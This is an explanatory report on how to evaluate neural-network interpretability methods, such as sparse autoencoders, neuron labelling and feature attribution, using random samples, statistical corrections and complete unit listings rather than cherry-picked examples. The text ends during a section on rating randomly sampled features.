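# How to evaluate methods for finding concepts in neural networks without relying on cherry-picked examples

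## What concept-discovery and attribution tools claim

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, billions of them in a large language model, and nobody can tell from these numbers alone how the network reaches its answers. Interpretability researchers build tools to find out. Concept-discovery tools search the network for parts that stand for something a person can name, such as curves or Arabic script. Feature-attribution tools score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output.

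Researchers often present a concept-discovery or attribution tool with a few examples where it works strikingly well. Readers cannot tell from these examples alone whether they are typical or cherry-picked. To test the tools properly, one first has to know exactly what they compute and what people conclude from the results.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neuron is one computing unit of a network. For each input, it computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, so the neuron is either off or on to some degree.

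The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is a direction along one axis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that networks represent concepts as directions, some of which coincide with neurons. The best-known hint of this comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near the vector for "queen". A feature is a direction that a tool proposes as representing one concept. A "unit" is either a neuron or a feature.

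Single neurons would be convenient to study, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. (A monosemantic unit responds to one.) Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they ruled out a subtle visual similarity among the three. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In another small language model, Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron, according to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Researchers still disagreed in 2026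 about how far single neurons can be interpreted.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, but with some interference, so that one active feature makes others look slightly active. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

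Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks, trained on artificial data, that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When features were often active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 makes each neighbour look active at about 0.31. The two far corners receive −0.81, which ReLU sets to zero. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

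A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network that has one on-off neuron and must predict the next word in four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one context, the network predicts that word correctly and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss (prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two contexts, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

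### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that no single neuron marks, something has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Write $x$ for the activations of a layer on one token (a word or piece of a word). The autoencoder holds a dictionary of directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, with more entries than the layer has neurons, and computes how strongly each is present:

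$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of dictionary entries:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and training adjusts the directions along with the weights $W_{enc}$ and the offsets $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$. The aim is to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

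The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalises feature activity, weighted by λ, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. Without that penalty, an autoencoder with more features than neurons could memorise its input, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) notes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2023) used the same two-part loss. A newer variant penalises the number of active features rather than their strength. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this variant to train dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries on a Qwen3 language model, aiming for 80 or 160 active features at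 a time.

Neither term of the loss measures meaning, so an autoencoder can score well with features that nobody can name, or with features that track patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple metric of whether their autoencoder was working but found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on several rough guides, including whether the features seemed interpretable on inspection.

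### Feature attribution

In attribution research the word "feature" changes its meaning and stands for a part of the input: a pixel, a word, a column in a table. Suppose that a bank's model takes an applicant's income, debt and years in the current job and returns a probability of approval. Over all applicants it averages 0.60. For one applicant it returns 0.35, and an attribution tool gives these scores: income +0.10, debt −0.30, years in job −0.05. They account for the whole gap:

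$$0.60 + 0.10 - 0.30 - 0.05 = 0.35$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Local accuracy alone is a weak check, because −0.05, −0.20 and 0 would add up to the same gap but give the applicant a different explanation. They proved that only one way of dividing the gap, the Shapley value from game theory, also meets two further conditions. The first is that an absent input scores zero. The second is that an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination with the others.

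The proof assumes a rule for what the model would output given only some of the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem doesn't specify this rule and that the choice matters. Suppose the bank's model uses only debt, and high earners tend to owe less. A tool that fills in an unknown debt with the average over all applicants gives income a score of zero. A tool that fills in the average among people with the same income also satisfies the theorem, but it gives income a nonzero score even though the model never uses income.

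Besides Shapley values, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists attribution methods that delete or replace parts of the input and observe how the output changes, methods that use gradients (how fast the output changes with each input), and methods that fit a simple model to approximate the network's behavior near one input.

An attribution explains a single output, as in "debt lowered this applicant's score by 0.30". A concept label such as "this neuron detects curves" is a generalisation about how a unit responds to every possible input, so a few images of curves are only a small part of the evidence needed to support it.

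### Five claims and their evidence

Researchers use these tools to claim that a unit responds to X, that it responds only to X, that the model uses it for Y, that most units are like it, or that one tool works better than another. These claims differ greatly in strength. Bricken and colleagues show the differences in their close study of one SAE feature, which appears to represent Arabic script.

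A unit responds to X if it is usually on when X is present. Checking this requires inputs that contain X and were collected without regard to the unit. Bricken and colleagues tested an Arabic-script feature with a rule that estimates from the characters alone whether a token is in Arabic script. Over 40 million tokens, the rule's estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the feature's activation. But in a set of random examples, the feature stayed off at five occurrences of the prefix "al-", where a different feature from the same dictionary fired.

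Testing the claim that a unit responds *only* to X requires checking what is present when the unit is active, at every level of activation. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens and 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where it is strongly active, so someone who looked only at the inputs with the highest activation would have thought the feature responded almost exclusively to Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues answer that strong activations matter most because they affect the output most. This holds well in their one-layer model but, as they acknowledge, rests on heuristic arguments in deeper ones. Exclusivity is hard to establish even with great effort. Olah and colleagues assembled seven kinds of evidence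 that certain neurons detect curves, including synthetic drawings and a reimplementation with weights set by hand, and still could not rule out a rare second trigger.

Whether the model *uses* a unit is a causal question, so researchers have to change the unit and watch the output rather than rely on correlation. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic feature from the activations, ran the rest of the model, and saw its predictions of Arabic characters get worse. This is a real check because the autoencoder was not trained on those outputs. Rai and colleagues note that probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a concept off the activations, can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how evidence that a concept can be decoded from a unit gets treated as evidence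 that the unit controls behaviour.

To claim that "most units are like this", researchers need to examine either all the units or a sample chosen by a rule fixed in advance. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the features in their detailed studies for ease of analysis. They chose Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as text) because a simple rule can recognise the character set of each, which isn't possible for text about fantasy games. These case studies prove that such features exist, but we can't learn much from them about the remaining thousands in a dictionary of 4,096.

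A claim that one tool beats another requires running both through the same test on the same model, selecting units in the same way, and reporting the score a worthless tool would get. Bricken and colleagues searched the model's neurons for one devoted to Arabic script. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top twenty examples, and it had just one such example. This is good evidence that the dictionary's Arabic-script feature doesn't simply reproduce a single neuron, but it would be an unfair comparison of dictionaries with neurons because the concept came from the dictionary.

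### Faithful, legible, plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers conflate several qualities of a good explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a person, and a plausible explanation can still be false of the model. They also mention readability, which this report calls legibility, meaning how easily a person can read and understand the explanation. A short, clear sentence can be legible but unconvincing.

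Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words a language model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions. The highlights on correct answers are plausible but unfaithful, since the tool picked them at random. So neither the users' approval nor their better decisions show that an explanation accurately describes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous in, for instance, a court, where a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend along with a persuasive account of its reasons.

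Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This goes a little too far, since a researcher can build a model whose workings are known in advance, but it seems right for ordinary models. They also warn against calling an explanation simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so someone will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

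### The demand for testable claims

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition and too little on claims that could turn out false. A vivid picture gives people a feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network. In an example they took from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to random visual noise, but a method that computes its ideal input may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like that noise. They said pictures of single neurons encourage people to assume that the picture is typical of what the neuron does, that the neuron has a definite job, and that its behaviour is typical of the network. Researchers who ablated units (switched them off) found reasons to doubt the last two assumptions. For example, removing a neuron well known as a detector of sentiment barely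 affected the network's ability to label sentiment.

The most useful part of Leavitt and Morcos's paper is a series of hypotheses about neurons that respond selectively to some property. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network) is untestable, because nobody can say what would count against it. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable but weak, since some may turn up by chance or do nothing. A better hypothesis predicts that accuracy will drop when researchers ablate such neurons. The strongest predicts that ablating curve-selective neurons will hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It is paired with a rival prediction that removing a direction spread over many neurons will do more damage, and experiments could refute either one. Leavitt and Morcos chose their two case studies, attribution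 and single neurons, for their failures, so their evidence shows that intuition misled researchers in those cases but not how often it does so.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an interpretation should be falsifiable (some test could disprove it), reproducible (the same mechanism turns up across runs and small changes) and predictive (it can be used to predict what the model will do on new kinds of input). They rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. Attention weights, which record how strongly a language model links one token to another, fail all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, in part because the concepts they recover depend on the data used to train them. These ratings are based on their reading of the literature, not on measurements.

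Their central example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and must choose a gender. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron causes the model to output the masculine article "el". The neuron may detect doctors, which would mean the model is biased, or it may detect men, which would mean the model is working correctly. Every example in the data fits both interpretations, as would a thousand more top-activating examples from the same source. To tell the two interpretations apart, the researcher has to find an example of a woman who is a doctor or a man who is not.

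## What selected examples can hide

Examples that fit only one interpretation can still mislead, because the researcher may have picked them for that reason. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a review of over 300 works on interpreting neural networks, calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". Cherry-picking leads readers to overestimate the methods, some of which have turned out to work well on only a fraction of examples. It may also steer the field towards methods that can explain only simple things, since those make the best showcases.

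Räuker and colleagues asked researchers to test their methods on tasks chosen at random or chosen to make them fail. They also wrote that papers should state explicitly when a method works only in limited cases. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, notes that many findings about how networks work internally still rest on small sets of examples.

Even an honest researcher who wants to show that a sparse autoencoder finds meaningful features has to select what to present. The researcher picks a method, a random seed (the number that fixes the method's chance elements), a model, a layer, which of thousands of units to show, a dataset in which to find each unit's top-activating examples, and the handful of those examples that will fit in a figure. The choice of dataset can mislead because a feature that responds to both elections and football finals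 may seem to respond only to elections in a dataset of political news. The researcher also decides when to stop, often without a written rule, and people tend to keep adjusting a disappointing result and to leave a pleasing one alone. With just three reasonable options for each of these eight choices, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible versions of the study, of which the reader sees one.

### The arithmetic of a good figure

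Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features and only 5 percent are clear, meaning that readers shown a feature's examples would agree on what it responds to. That is still about 819 clear features, enough to fill a 20-panel figure 40 times without repeating one. A dictionary with 95 percent clear features could produce a figure that looks the same. If the researcher had drawn the 20 features at random, the figure would be overwhelming evidence that it did not come from the 5 percent dictionary, since the chance of drawing 20 clear features from that dictionary is about 1 in 10²⁶.

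Random samples give usable estimates, though small ones are rough. Suppose 24 of 30 randomly drawn features are clear. The estimate is 80 percent, and the Wilson formula, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, gives the 95 percent interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 30$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from about 63 to 90 percent. To narrow it to about five percentage points either side, the researcher would need about 250 features. The size of the dictionary hardly affects the interval, so a sample of 30 features gives about as precise an estimate for a dictionary of 16 million as for one of 16,384.

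A perfect score on a small sample can also hide failures. If a share $p$ of features fail, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 draws is $(1-p)^{50}$, which stays above 5 percent until $p$ reaches about 0.06. So even if all 50 sampled features succeed, about 6 percent of the features in this dictionary, or nearly a thousand, could still fail.

These figures assume that the researcher draws one sample and reports it. If half the features are clear, the chance that at least 14 out of 20 random features are clear is about 6 percent. But a researcher who draws ten samples with different random seeds and reports the best one has a 45 percent chance of getting such a result. A random sample drawn from the most active features also describes only those features.

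### When attribution methods disagree

In feature attribution, the choice of method alone can change the explanation of a prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared when two methods picked out different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but didn't much mind if the scores differed in size, because the methods use different scales. One had seen two methods disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan denial.

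Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. LIME and KernelSHAP alter the input and measure how the output changes, and the other four use gradients. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, they compared each method's 11 highest-scoring words and counted how often two methods had the same word at the same rank. For most pairs of methods, this happened less than 10 percent of the time. On criminal defendants' records, which had only seven attributes each, 10 of the 15 pairs produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants.

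On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, but 0.001 between two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels. The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different things. For example, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an input, while a Shapley value describes the effect of leaving the input out. But anyone who runs all six methods can choose to publish only the one whose results suit them.

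Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition is worrying because if a model uses something absurd, the explanation that reveals it will seem less plausible. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, and only two proposed using a measure such as fidelity (faithfulness).

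Researchers must also choose among faithfulness metrics. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* observes that there are so many that users still don't know how to proceed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more about them. That would leave less room for picking a convenient method, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

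### Whether an outsider could tell

Selective reporting would do less harm if outsiders could detect it. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, which concerns explanations of how an input would have to change to change the model's output. In their example, Alice asks Bob why his model rejected her loan application. Bob replies that the model would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He doesn't mention that it would also have accepted her if she had been a man. Both explanations are true of the model, but Bob had said he preferred explanations with as few changes as possible, and the one he withheld changes one attribute while the one he gave changes two.

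Their definition starts from a set of models $\mathcal{F}$ and a set of explanation methods $\mathcal{A}$. A method run with a different random seed counts as a different method. The admissible explanations for a person $x$ are all those that some method in the set produces for some model in the set:

$$E(x) = \{\, A(f, x) : A \text{ in } \mathcal{A},\ f \text{ in } \mathcal{F} \,\}$$

A utility function $u(x, e)$ scores each explanation $e$, for instance by how few attributes it changes, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first in the whole set. This definition does not depend on the provider's intentions, so someone who returns the second-best explanation by accident has also cherry-picked.

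The utility function is the weak point because a provider can choose it after seeing the explanations. Hinns and colleagues imagine a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Each of five changes would get her the loan. In the distances below, a change of gender or job type counts as 1, and income and age are scaled from 0 to 1 across the six profiles.

| Option | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Attributes changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
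|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| B | €30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| C | €26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| D | €35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| E | €30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

If the provider ranks the options by number of changes, he should report option A, which reveals that gender matters. To avoid reporting it, he can say that he ranks by distance, which is a standard choice and puts option C first. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment omittance.

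How much an auditor can find out depends on access. With full access, the auditor has the code, the models, the seeds and the utility function that the provider claims to have used. Hinns and colleagues tested this case on Adult, a public dataset of census records. They ran a tool called DiCE with ten seeds, which gave ten candidate explanations per person. Bob, the provider, secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When he claimed to minimise distance, Alice, now the auditor, could rerun his code and find closer explanations that he had passed over. When he claimed to minimise the number of changes, many candidates tied, and Alice could detect the manipulation for none of the first ten people and eight of the first hundred. At that rate, an audit of ten randomly chosen people would miss it 43 percent of the time.

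With partial access, an auditor lacks something, such as the seed or the model itself. Hinns and colleagues studied this case with 200 runs, half of which were barred from changing sensitive attributes, and averaged the number of changed attributes over the same 500 people. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes than the unrestricted one. This can happen because DiCE changes one attribute at random, then two, and so on until it succeeds, so banning some attributes can prevent useless attempts. Changing the seed often affected the quality scores more than the secret ban did, so a cherry-picked run looked like an ordinary one.

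Auditors who have only the finished explanations face an even harder task. They could prove cherry-picking by finding a single better alternative, but to rule it out they would have to check every admissible explanation. Hinns and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general if the provider could have used any model and any method. They found one exception. If a provider claims to use a linear model, but its explanations imply that a higher income helps men and hurts women, the claim must be false, because income has the same effect for everyone in a linear model.

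The experiments leave some room for detection. In the other 75 pairs the restricted run did no better than the unrestricted one, so an auditor with many runs could see a difference that a single run hides. The tests also used only quality scores, whereas an auditor who can query the model could change the sex on each record and see whether the decision changes. But the experiments show that reproducing a result is not enough, because Alice can rerun Bob's code and confirm that it could have produced his explanation without learning anything about the runs he threw away. Hinns and colleagues therefore want providers to declare their seeds in advance or average over several, and each industry to agree on standard procedures.

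### From counterfactuals to concepts

Most of this also applies to concept discovery. One difference is that a bank reporting its top-ranked explanation is honest by the definition of Hinns and colleagues, whereas a figure showing the top-ranked SAE features misleads readers who take them as typical. Researchers can still choose the utility afterwards, by looking at the features first and then deciding whether a "good" feature is one with similar top examples or one whose ablation changes the output. Readers still can't see discarded runs. Cherry-picking is easier to detect when the dictionary is published, because anyone can draw 30 features from it at random. But a concept label is harder to check than a counterfactual, because it covers every possible input, while an auditor can check a counterfactual by running the model once.

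*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much a researcher's choices can affect the explanation found for a network's behaviour. The study used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale searched for the circuit, the set of connections that produces this behaviour, while varying seven analytic choices. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers where it is mainly located.

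The statements differed in 73 percent of pairs. The most common statement (41 percent) placed the behaviour in a large circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28 percent) placed it in a small circuit in the late layers. Using the same method to evaluate circuits reduced disagreement more than matching any other choice, but 59 percent of pairs still differed.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers they were in, 27 percent of pairs disagreed, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. So the circuits carry some information about the model, but an analyst who wanted a particular answer could often find a defensible method that produced it. Mahale tested one model on one task, and larger models may show more or less disagreement.

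### Correcting for thousands of tests

A researcher who tests thousands of features will find some striking ones by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested. A researcher who tests 32,768 features for a link with positive film reviews, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false positive on each, should expect about 1,600 hits even if none of the features is linked to them.

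One remedy is to control the false discovery rate. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, define it as the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries:

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of false discoveries}}{\text{number of discoveries}}\right]$$

Model-X knockoffs is a method that pairs every variable with a synthetic counterpart, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other variables as the originals do, but the researcher creates them without looking at the outcome. A statistical model then predicts the outcome from originals and knockoffs together, and each gets a score for how much it contributes to the prediction. An original with no link to the outcome, once the other variables are taken into account, is as likely to score lower than its knockoff as higher. The number of knockoffs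 that clearly outscore their originals therefore roughly estimates how many originals clearly outscored their knockoffs by chance.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to a dictionary of 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, made a twin for each, and trained a classifier to tell positive from negative sentences. Each feature's score $W_j$ is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its twin's weight. The method then accepts all features that score at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ for which

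$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. With 129 wins, the inequality holds only if there were at most 11 losses of that size.

The procedure limits the average share of false discoveries to 10 percent over many repetitions, but the share in any one run may be higher. Enkhbayar therefore overstates the guarantee in writing that researchers can now report that at most 10 percent of the 129 discoveries are false. The guarantee also assumes that the researcher knows how the features are distributed. Candès and colleagues offered preliminary evidence that an estimate is good enough, but Enkhbayar's twins follow a bell curve, which is a poor match for SAE features. One of the highest-scoring features was zero on 95 percent of the sentences, whereas a bell-curve twin is almost never exactly zero.

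The result also doesn't establish that the 75 percent of the 512 features that failed the test represent noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar concludes. The test concerns only sentiment, so a feature that tracks courtroom dramas would fail it and still be a good feature. A relevant feature may also fail because the test is too weak to detect it. The filter by activity had already removed 98 percent of the dictionary, including any rare features that matter for sentiment. Passing the test shows that a feature is statistically associated with the labels, but as Enkhbayar acknowledges, this need not mean that the model uses it. The test also doesn't show what the feature represents.

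Statistical corrections account for chance, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a deeper problem. Several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well, and more data won't distinguish between them. The more explanations a researcher considers, the more likely it is that a false one fits.

### What one good example proves

Olah and Jermyn make a respectable case for hand-picked examples in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that interpretability is too young a science to rely on statistics alone, because researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to test and rarely get a new one from a single number. A single number can also mislead, as when a change to how their team trained sparse autoencoders looked promising on summary statistics but no longer did once someone examined the features.

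Olah and Jermyn propose trusting a qualitative result when it shows a pattern too intricate to come from noise or from the instrument. When Robert Hooke drew cells under a microscope in the seventeenth century, he had found something real, even if he had also looked at hundreds of dull specimens and not reported them. Olah and Jermyn count the pattern of weights between curve-detecting neurons as another such result. They exclude some attribution maps, whose rich structure comes mainly from the underlying photograph.

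Selected examples do seem able to show that a feature exists, as with the Arabic-script feature. Exploration also needs examples, since somebody has to notice a pattern before anyone can test it, though the test then needs new examples. But readers can't infer from 20 good features what the rest of the dictionary is like, just as nobody could have inferred from Hooke's drawing how much of a plant consists of cells. For that, they need to know how many features the researcher looked at. In the dictionary where 5 percent of features are clear, the researcher would have to look at about 400 to find 20 clear ones for the figure.

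## Complete listings and random samples of a network's units

To avoid reporting on only a chosen few of a network's units, researchers can use a program to label every unit in a layer and show them all on a website. People who rate units by hand can cover only a sample, but they can examine each unit more closely. Any resulting percentage still depends on which examples the raters saw and which units they left out.

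### Labelling every unit by program

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled all the units in a layer of an image classifier without choosing which ones to show. They first merged several sets of labelled images into one collection, Broden, which covers more than a thousand concepts. Its labels for objects, parts of objects, materials and colours mark exact pixels, while those for textures and scenes apply to the whole image.

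Each unit in these networks scans the image and produces a map with one activation per location. The procedure for a unit is:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each location.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all locations in the collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above the threshold.
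4. For each concept, measure how well the marked regions overlap with the regions labelled as that concept.
5. Give the unit the label of the best-matching concept if the overlap score exceeds 0.04.

The score is the area in both regions divided by the area in either, summed over the images $x$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

$M_k(x)$ is the region that unit $k$ marks, and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$. Suppose a unit marks 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 30,000, and 6,000 pixels are in both regions. The score is 6,000 / 34,000, or about 0.18, so the unit counts as a lamp detector. Bau and colleagues then counted how many different concepts had at least one detector, so twenty dog detectors in a layer count as one concept.

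The cutoff of 0.04 is lenient when the two regions are equally large, because they need to share only about 8 percent of their area. But for some concepts it is impossible to reach. A unit marks about 0.5 percent of all pixels, so for a colour that covers a fifth of them, the score can't rise much above 0.005 / 0.2 = 0.025, even if every pixel the unit marks has that colour. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Their counts are therefore better for comparing networks than for estimating what share of units people can understand.

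One of their comparisons tests whether the procedure would find just as many concepts in arbitrary combinations of units. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and replaced them with 256 random combinations of the same units. This rotated the space of activations without losing information, so a suitably adjusted network would classify images exactly as before. The number of distinct concepts the procedure found fell by 80 percent, which shows that the original units line up with nameable concepts far better than arbitrary directions do.

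### What a fixed list of concepts misses

A unit that responds to something absent from Broden scores badly, even if a person can see clearly what it responds to. To measure this effect, Bau and colleagues showed online workers the 15 images with the regions that most excited a unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's lowest layer, workers accepted an earlier human description for 57 of 96 units, but accepted the program's label for only 37 percent of those 57. In the highest layer, they accepted a human description for 194 of 256 units, and the program's label for 71 percent of those 194. The accepted program labels therefore cover about 22 percent of all units in the lowest layer and 54 percent in the highest. Broden has plenty of objects for the high layers but too few of the simple shapes and textures that low layers respond to.

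A list can also supply a label that is close but wrong. The program labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and labelled another with the texture "chequered" where a person had called it a windows detector. The first two labels would predict different responses to a striped shirt, and the second two would predict different responses to a chessboard.

The procedure also keeps only the best label, so the InceptionV1 neuron that fires for cat faces and car fronts could be counted as a cat detector, and the count would not show that it responds to cars. Weaker responses are missed too, because the procedure discards everything below the top 0.5 percent.

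### Browsers of every unit

Researchers can also publish every unit and let readers judge. OpenAI Microscope, a website that opened in 2020, did this for the neurons of several image classifiers. Neuronpedia hosts pages for the features of many sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues built a browser for all the features in 90 dictionaries. Each feature's page shows text that activates it at various strengths, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and how the model's predictions change without it.

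Readers can use such a browser to check what a figure leaves out, by drawing their own random sample, looking at weak activations and counting a feature's near-copies. For example, a figure might show one feature for the word "the" in mathematical text, while one of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Knowing this changes a reader's estimate of how many concepts the dictionary contains.

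Bricken and colleagues also made a view that starts from the text, listing every feature active on each token of 25 passages. A researcher could still pick favorable passages, but couldn't hide the confusing features that fire alongside the clear ones.

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) looked for directions in InceptionV1 along which one visual property changes, such as the angle of an edge. They generated 32 images along each direction. Their printed figure has room for only the "most informative 6" of these, so they offer an interactive demo for browsing. They put their interpretations in an appendix because people tend to notice the change they expect.

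Interpreting each direction took about two minutes. At that pace, one person would need 137 hours to interpret the 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, and more than two years of full-time work for the 131,072 features in their largest dictionary. Few readers will do this, so a browser is mostly useful for checking a sample.

### Rating a random sample

Bricken and colleagues had one author, Adam Jermyn, rate randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn first formed an interpretation from the text on which the unit fired and the tokens it made more likely, then scored it on this rubric:

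| What the rater judges | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the tokens that activate the unit fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
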